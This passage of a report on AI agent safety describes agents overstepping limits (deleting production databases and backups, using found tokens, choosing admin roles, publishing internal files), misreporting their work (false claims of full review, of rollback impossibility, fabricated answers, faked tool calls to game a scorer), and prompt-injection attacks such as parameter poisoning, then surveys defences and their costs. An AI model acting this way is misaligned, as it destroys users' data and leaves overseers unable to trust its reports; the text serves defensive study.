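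Agents also find ways around obstacles. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (June 2026) described asking Claude Fable 5 why a web page had a stray scrollbar. The operating system blocked one method of finding the browser window, so the agent used another and took screenshots. It edited the application's templates to simulate a key press and wrote a small web server to collect measurements. This did no harm, and the eventual fix took two lines. But Willison took it as a reminder that an agent with a command line can do anything its user could do by typing commands.

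### False reports of success

An agent can also make up an account of its own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit. Software checked which files each agent had opened, and a model compared that record with the agent's final report.

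The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all reports were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so agents probably mislead less often on short tasks. But the test was lenient in counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line of it.

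An agent can also get around an obstacle by making up an answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model did when asked for facts, such as an account balance, that its lookup tool failed to provide. When the tool reported an error, the model always said that it had no answer. When the tool reported success but had blanked out the value, the model gave an unsupported answer, or a false excuse for not answering, 45.3% of the time. Most of the tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model, so current rates may be lower.

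An agent may use an invented balance in its next tool call, for example to decide how much to transfer. A false report of success can do similar damage, because the user stops looking for a problem that still exists. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, a developer told Claude to add new code without changing any existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. Claude then said that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there.

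The most extreme case that Smyth and colleagues cite is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to run in isolation hacked Hugging Face's infrastructure while trying to game the scoring of a test. Some tried ways to tamper with their transcripts, which they expected the scorer to read. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls.

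### How common serious damage is

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched the logs of 20,574 real programming sessions and found 16,118 moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of these cases, misread what the developer wanted in 27% and misreported its own work in 23%, with some cases falling into more than one group. Problems became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but misreporting made up a growing share of them.

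About 90% of the problems only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Just 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, or about one in every 1,900 sessions. That figure is rough because a model graded the severity, and its grades matched those of human experts only 64% of the time. The logs also omit any damage the developer didn't mention to the agent.

Al Hasan and Biswas found much more serious failures. They confirmed 547 incidents from bug reports on GitHub and rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical in severity. The two results are compatible because people rarely file a public report about a small annoyance. Bug reports are useful for learning which failures are possible, but session logs are a better guide to how common they are.

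### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Before the deletion, according to Tom's Hardware, he had complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data, but he still felt positive about the product on the eighth day.

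On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still run the command.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes, and Lemkin did get the data back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data, and reports that the false claim caused a delay. The claim could have done far more damage if Lemkin had believed it and started again with an empty database.

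Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and did not dispute the main facts. He said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

It is still unclear why the agent ran the command. In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent said it had "panicked", according to SFist (2025), but an agent can fabricate such an explanation too.

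### A course platform wiped by a clean-up

Alexey Grigorev, who runs free online data engineering courses, published a detailed post-mortem of an accident in February 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how he used Claude Code to move a small website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The job relied on Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services and lists them in a "state file". Terraform treats any service missing from the list as nonexistent.

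Grigorev already used Terraform for the course platform and decided to add the new site to the same set-up, which would save $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping the two separate, but he overruled it. The accident then unfolded in about an hour on the evening of 26 February:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list to work from, Terraform began creating a second copy of everything.
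2. He noticed, stopped it, and told Claude to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets of services. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. Claude had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one. It said that a single command, "terraform destroy", would be cleaner and simpler. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

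The command removed everything on the list, including the platform's servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work. It also removed the automatic backups.

Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the platform would have survived if Claude had kept deleting them one by one, or had checked the list before destroying everything on it. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, based on a later interview, more accurately describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Unlike Replit's agent, Claude answered correctly when Grigorev asked where the database was, saying that it had been deleted.

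Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a faster AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. The support team found a backup that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Without that copy, the records of older courses would have been permanently lost.

### Three actions that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code with automatic review. Anthropic describes three actions that the reviewer blocked inside the company.

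- Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and failed. It then set out to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also lined up deletions that would have removed hundreds of processors from training jobs in progress.
- An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

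The first is a workaround like the ones Willison saw, but it would have made an internal document public. In the third, the broader role would have given access to the bills, so checking whether the task succeeded would not have caught the error.

These examples show that capable models still attempt such actions, even at the company that trains them. They are weaker evidence that the reviewer works, because Anthropic chose three cases where it succeeded and didn't report how many harmful actions got through.

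### The comparison of flagged sessions

Among customer sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic counted harm as serious from level 7, which covers damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

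The difference doesn't show that automatic review prevented harm. Automatic review was not yet the default, so the people who used it had chosen it. If developers preferred to approve actions themselves on production systems, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even if both methods worked equally well. The comparison could also understate any benefit of automatic review, because people leave automatic sessions running for longer, which gives the agent more time to do damage.

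The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flags. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode contained serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 of the 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of the 100,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones would contain serious harm, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in either mode. It also included only customers who had agreed to share their data for training and analysis, and they may work differently from other customers.

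The grading is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't report whether people checked the model's grades. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models acting as judges tend to accept an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it finished the job. If Anthropic's grader also relied on agents' accounts of their work, it could have missed harm that those accounts left out. Even random errors affecting both groups could distort the ratio, because serious harm was rare in both.

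To measure the effect of automatic review, Anthropic would have to assign sessions to the two modes at random and count the harm in all of them. The existing data do show that serious accidents can still happen under manual approval, which fits the evidence that people approve actions out of habit. Anthropic still advises customers to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Who is to blame

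Grigorev called the accident "my fault" because he had never fully tested his backups and had let the agent run commands he should have checked. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, mostly blamed his suppliers for a similar loss. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane explains that Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database and its backups. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

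Crane faulted Cursor because its agent broke written rules against destructive commands. He also faulted the hosting company, Railway, because it let a single request delete everything without confirmation. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, points out that the request carried a valid token and that Railway offered tokens with narrower access. But it concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway recovered the data and now allows 48 hours to undo such deletions, as it already did for deletions made on its website. Tom's Hardware read the post as admitting some fault.

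This kind of request was dangerous even without AI. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, a Railway customer trying to fix a fault had used one to delete the wrong production volume, according to *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway therefore knew that customers could destroy their data this way by mistake, which weakens its defence that it had only honoured a valid token.

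PocketOS could have prevented the loss too. Programmers in a FreeBSD forum thread about Crane's post asked why anyone would let an agent reach both the data and all the backups. They also argued over the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. One objected that a program that predicts text can't confess to anything. Crane could check the list against the actual rules, but the agent's statement that it had guessed doesn't show what caused the deletion or who should have prevented it.

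Despite their disagreements, Crane and Railway largely agree that software outside the model has to limit what an agent can destroy, because a written rule may not stop it. That means restricted credentials, separate backups and a way to undo deletions. Railway may not be able to rescue other customers as it did PocketOS. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked Railway for the same help. Someone replied that this was a very different case, because Railway's safeguards were for events such as the deletion of a whole volume.

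## Defences for agents: designs, costs and evidence

Restricted credentials and separate backups limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't change whether it follows a stranger's instructions. Some defences try to make the model, or a second model, better at detecting attacks. Others assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker, and use ordinary software to limit what it can then do or to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

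Nearly every defence also stops the agent from doing some legitimate work, so developers have to weigh that cost against the attacks it stops.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences change how software presents outside text to the model, so developers can add them without retraining it. Spotlighting marks or encodes the outside text, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after it.

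Marking barely affects ordinary work, but it also does little to stop attacks. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) tested spotlighting on three small or old models in AgentDojo's four simulated settings. The share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack fell from 54.0% to 52.8%, and the attack success rate fell only from 30.5% to 28.3%. The test used fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks have beaten spotlighting 99% of the time.

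*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term parameter poisoning for attacks that leave the user's request intact and change one detail. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay a supplier, the attacker plants a false account number instead of ordering a second payment. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B used the attacker's value in 134 of 144 cases without a defence, and in 100 with spotlighting.

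### Training models and scanning text

Training a model to ignore instructions in data adds no delay when the agent runs, though it can make the model refuse some harmless requests. The benefit can be large. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Against the older GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 43% to 88% of the time, depending on the kind of task. Training probably explains much of the gap, but the attack's wording has been public since 2024, so the low rate may partly reflect familiarity with it. Other defences are also hard to evaluate on a resistant model, because almost any defence added to it will look nearly perfect.

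A detector is a separate, usually small model that scans each page or email and removes anything that looks like a planted instruction. Ma and colleagues tested detectors with an adaptive attack in which another model rewrote the planted text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. One detector, PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

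Detectors also make agents complete fewer ordinary tasks. PIGuard and another detector, ProtectAI, cut the share completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. The detector in Lim and colleagues' experiment reduced attack success to 6.0%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 54.0% to 33.2%.

How well a detector works also depends on what the user asks for. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" fully specifies the action. With "Pay the bill in this file", the amount and recipient come from the file, and with "do all the tasks on my to-do list", the actions come from the list as well. The rewritten attacks succeeded against PIGuard 17.3% of the time when the request was fully specified and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action open. A planted item on a to-do list doesn't need to look like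 an attack, because the user has asked the agent to do everything on the list. Users can reduce the risk by naming the action and the recipient themselves.

### Reviewing actions automatically

An automatic reviewer is a model that examines each proposed action and blocks any that seem dangerous or unrelated to the user's request. It can catch the agent's own mistakes as well as planted instructions, and it doesn't tire as human approvers do. But its judgement can be wrong, and it often relies on material that the attacker has influenced.

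DRIFT, a research system, derives a plan from the user's request and has a model judge any departure from it. In Ma and colleagues' test on GPT-4o-mini, 2.6% of fixed attacks and 6.4% of adaptive ones succeeded, much lower rates than with most detectors. DRIFT's effect on ordinary task completion depended on the agent's model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, completion fell from 70.2% to 45.6%. Reviewing also takes time, and Lim and colleagues found that DRIFT and two similar systems added between 2.2 and 13.6 calls to the agent's model per task.

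A reviewer can also approve the right action with the wrong details. Parameter poisoning still succeeded in 40% of Wang and colleagues' cases with DRIFT in place, because a payment to the attacker's account looks much like the payment the user requested.

In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) accept that some security decisions need a model, because fixed rules can't cover every situation. They recommend showing the model only a short, structured description of the proposed change and asking it one narrow question. This gives an attacker much less room to influence the answer than if the model read a whole web page.

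### Limits enforced by ordinary software

A firewall applies its rules without interpreting the text, so an attacker's wording can't persuade it to open a connection. This is the main advantage of ordinary software over a model, and it applies to accidents as well as attacks.

A sandbox protects files, credentials and systems outside it, but not anything the developer puts inside. An email assistant in a sandbox, for example, still has access to the user's email. The agent also can't use anything the developer leaves out. Sandboxes can have flaws too, and Willison has remarked on how good frontier models have become at finding ways through firewalls.

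Network restrictions limit where an agent can send data. A list of approved domains stops a direct request to an attacker's server, but some approved sites accept uploads or forward requests, as several of the reported leaks showed. Stricter rules, such as those for Claude's web_fetch tool, limit which individual addresses an agent may open, so planted instructions can't make it open an address that contains stolen data. These rules also prevent Claude from following a useful link it finds on a page.

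An agent's credentials determine what a successful attacker can do. A read-only database account can't delete records, and a token that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it the next day. For programming agents, Willison recommends credentials tied to accounts outside the live system, with strict spending limits. A stolen key with a $50 limit can't run up a bill of more than $50. Separate accounts don't suit an agent whose job is to repair the live system, and someone has to set them up and maintain them.

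Backups make deletions reversible, but not document leaks or payments. They also need to be stored where the agent can't delete them. The agents that wiped Alexey Grigorev's course platform and PocketOS's booking records removed backups along with the data.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode applies network restrictions to a consumer product, ChatGPT. It is optional and is meant to block the last step of a data theft, when ChatGPT sends the stolen material out. OpenAI announced it in February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

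OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what the setting turns off or limits. ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, so browsing sends no request to a site the attacker controls. It doesn't load images from the web, which closes the route that EchoLeak and ForcedLeak used. Deep research and agent mode are unavailable, ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and code written in its Canvas editor can't connect to the network. Users can still upload files and generate images.

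Even in Lockdown Mode, planted text can reach the model through a stored web page or an uploaded file. Suppose a contract has a cancellation fee, but the supplier has hidden a sentence in it telling AI systems to report that there is none. A user who asks for a summary may get a false answer even though no data leaks. Anyone relying on the summary should still read the cancellation clause.

Lockdown Mode may also leave attackers some ways to get data out, and OpenAI does not guarantee that it prevents data theft. In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, and administrators decide which to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid any action whose effects an attacker might be able to see, even in a trusted app. Posting to a page that outsiders can read would be one such action. Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and users can switch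 it off for a single chat.

The help page reports no attack tests, so the case for Lockdown Mode rests on its design. Willison approved of it because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote that the mode isn't meant for everyone, but is worth the lost features for people whose identity or work puts them at higher risk.

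### How CaMeL handles one request

Another approach keeps the agent's tools but prevents untrusted text from controlling how it uses them. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model handles the user's requests and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. A quarantined model processes that text but has no tools.

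Researchers at Google DeepMind developed the idea into CaMeL in 2025. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the document's name.

The privileged model writes a plan before anything opens the notes. CaMeL uses a restricted form of the programming language Python, and a simplified plan looks like this:

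```
notes   = find_notes("last meeting")
address = reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title   = reader("document Bob wants", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

The quarantined model reads the notes and extracts the address and the title. The software can require the address to have the form of an email address. The privileged model never sees either value. It has written only the names "address" and "title" into the plan, so an instruction in the notes to forward the whole inbox can't add a step.

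The notes could still contain a false address for Bob. In Willison's original design, the reader might return that address and the assistant would send the document to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL runs the plan with its own interpreter, which labels each value with its source and who may read it. Each new value inherits the labels of the values it came from, so the interpreter treats the address as untrusted, like the notes.

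Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a policy, a rule written in ordinary code. If the address belongs to a trusted contact, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise it can ask the user. Another policy can check whether the recipient is allowed to read the file. Without that policy, a false title in the notes could make the assistant send Bob a document he shouldn't have.

This protection also interrupts legitimate tasks. If Bob is a new client whose real address appears only in the notes, CaMeL will stop in the same way. Someone also has to write and update the policies, and Willison worries that users will find this difficult and tire of approving exceptions.

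### What CaMeL costs

Wang and colleagues compared CaMeL, with its policies switched on, with other defences against parameter poisoning. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 90% |
| MELON | 79% | 87% |
| Spotlighting | 69% | 92% |
| DRIFT | 40% | 86% |
| AuthorityFlow | 9% | 83% |
| CaMeL | 0.7% | 44% |

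CaMeL stopped all but one of the 144 attacks, but it completed 63 ordinary tasks instead of 130. Some attacks may have failed only because the agent couldn't do the task. AuthorityFlow, Wang and colleagues' own system, uses a model to trace each value to its source and check whether that source has the authority to supply it. For example, a bank's payee record is allowed to supply an account number, but a customer review is not.

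Other tests found a similar drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. According to Lim and colleagues, the defence that stopped agent data injection in Choi and colleagues' experiment was also a strict version of CaMeL. It more than halved task completion. The researchers who ran these tests were promoting their own systems or attacks, and may not have tuned CaMeL as carefully as its designers would. But the results are too similar for the drop to be a quirk of one test.

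CaMeL's policies seem to account for much of the loss of useful work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran a version of CaMeL without policies on five models, and the loss was modest for the strongest ones. A benchmark overstates the loss if it counts a blocked email as a failure when a real user would have approved it, but it also leaves out the time the user would spend on approvals.

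Benchmarks can also make fixed plans look better than they are. A plan written in advance can fail when a tool has changed or a program is missing, and CaMeL can't write a new plan after seeing the error. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan or its policies. A programmer fixing a bug changes plans often, so CaMeL would probably hurt an agent's performance more in that job than it does on AgentDojo.

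### Where separation breaks down

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator treated this instruction as data, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which took the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

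The fix passes instructions and data between agents separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. Because that last improvement is small, the demonstration is better evidence of the flaw than the average rates.

Labels can also miss a leak. Suppose a plan changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is low. If the variable stays the same, an observer can infer that the balance is high, but CaMeL adds a secret label only when the variable changes. Garby and colleagues show how such a plan could get information past the policy check. An attacker whose text never reaches the planner can't simply ask for a plan like this, but the flaw means CaMeL's labels aren't a complete guarantee.

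Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen need a different kind of plan. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for whatever the screen might show. The plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed 28% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts at each. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could trigger the branch for closing cookie notices and make the agent click through to the attacker's site.

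Counting successful attacks doesn't show whether a design leaks data in subtler ways. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes comparing an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker who plants text learns nothing about the user's data beyond what the imaginary agent would also reveal. This separates the harm of an injection from disclosures caused by the user's own request, such as telling Bob which document he asked for.

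### Six design patterns

Developers can also restrict an agent to a narrower job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. All are meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering a harmful action after the agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
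| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little, though the agent can't handle anything outside the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a document wrongly classified |
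| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's answers without seeing them | Make the reader return a false value |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Plant text in other material that the model still reads |

For example, an assistant using the map-reduce design might have to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model looks at each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can falsely pass as an invoice, but it can't make the assistant collect other files or email them elsewhere.

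Context minimisation is meant for cases where the user may be an attacker or may paste in text from a malicious site. If a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a discount, the software first turns the request into a database search. It then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply from the search results alone.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten kinds of agent. They analyse what planted text can reach in each design, so their conclusions aren't limited to the attacks somebody thought to try, but they hold only if developers implement the pattern correctly. The patterns also deliberately limit what an agent can do. For example, an action selector that can only look up orders and reset passwords can't help a customer dispute a charge.

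### Two successors from 2026

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close the gaps they found in CaMeL. Every value carries a label, and a computer-checked proof shows that every program in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running, has a property called noninterference. This means that if two runs differ only in their secret data, each public output is equally likely in both. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes. A related theorem shows that the user's secrets are protected even when an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

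With its checks always on, Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies off, whereas turning those policies on halved the number CaMeL completed. This is a strong result, but it covers only one of AgentDojo's four settings. The proof also doesn't establish which data a developer should label as secret or which exceptions to permit.

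Lim and colleagues' SPILLWAY drops the fixed plan and lets the agent work step by step as usual, while ordinary software checks the destination of each action. This check relies on tools returning some information in dedicated fields. When an agent reads an email, the mail tool supplies the sender's address in its own field, while the attacker's instructions usually arrive in the body. SPILLWAY lets the agent reply to the sender but blocks it from sending anything to an address that appears only in the body.

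This rule also blocks some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. A model can review a refusal and allow the action, but never if the address was in text that SPILLWAY had removed as a suspected attack.

In 2,847 tests of SPILLWAY against AgentDojo's standard attack, no agent sent anything to an attacker's target. The agents completed 52.2% of their ordinary tasks, 97% as many as without a defence. Attacks from PISmith, a model trained to write them, redirected an average of 0.6% of actions. But Lim and colleagues used small or old models and replayed attacks written for other systems. An attacker who could repeatedly test SPILLWAY might do better.

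SPILLWAY protects only the destination of an action. If an attacker emails the user directly, the attacker's address appears in the sender field, so SPILLWAY may accept it as a reply address. Planted text can also lead the agent to include false statements in a message to the right person. Randori and SPILLWAY suggest that a strong defence doesn't have to halve an agent's usefulness, though nobody has compared them on the same tasks and models.

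### Removing a capability or adding layers

Practitioners disagree about how to secure an agent that has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Willison argues that the only reliable way to prevent data theft is to remove one part, usually the ability to send data out. Others would keep all three and combine several imperfect defences.

An article in *The Economist* in September 2025 argued for layered defences by comparing AI developers with Victorian engineers, who built bridges stronger than necessary because they couldn't be sure of the quality of their iron. Willison liked the comparison for AI software in general but rejected it for security, because the engineers didn't face an attacker searching for weak points.

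Layered defences help more when they fail on different attacks. Suppose two defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If half of the attacks that the first misses also get past the second, 5% get past both. Two models that read the same planted text may well fail together. A detector and a spending limit are less likely to, because text that gets past the detector doesn't change the limit. Results from Wang and colleagues support combining different kinds of check. Adding AuthorityFlow to defences against planted instructions greatly reduced parameter poisoning, and attacks with planted instructions still rarely succeeded.

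Researchers who design whole systems are divided as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they advise building agents for specific jobs. Xiang and colleagues want general-purpose agents that can change their plans, and accept that a model or a person will have to make some decisions. One of their reasons is that some requests are ambiguous however good the model is. For example, the word "urgent" alone doesn't determine which emails a particular user would consider urgent.

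The case for removing a capability is strongest when the agent can do its job without it and one successful attack would cause serious, permanent harm. An assistant that summarises medical records, for example, does not need to load images from strangers' websites. Layers of defence are easier to justify when the agent needs the capability to do its job and mistakes are reversible, as when a programming agent works on a copy of a project. If an agent needs a dangerous capability and the harm would be permanent, neither approach is satisfactory, and the safest choice may be to leave that step to a person who has time to check it.

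The table combines Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies with the software limits described above.

| Use | Suitable limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers' questions about orders | A fixed list of actions; delete the customer's message before writing the reply | The agent can't handle unusual requests |
| Analysing private documents | No live web requests, as in Lockdown Mode | Planted text distorts the answer |
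| Managing email and a calendar | Fix the plan before reading messages; send only to known contacts | A real contact receives a false message |
| Screening CVs | A separate reader for each CV, with no tools and a restricted form of answer | A candidate inflates their own rating |
| Booking travel | An isolated reader for web pages; a spending limit; the user confirms the payment | False reviews lead to a poor choice |
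| Querying a database | A read-only account; fix the query before reading the results | Planted text in a record distorts the summary |
| Organising files | Access to one folder; no network; backups the agent can't reach | The agent puts files in the wrong place |
| Writing software | A sandbox; few approved sites; short-lived credentials for test systems only; separate backups | Harmful code gets into the project and runs later |
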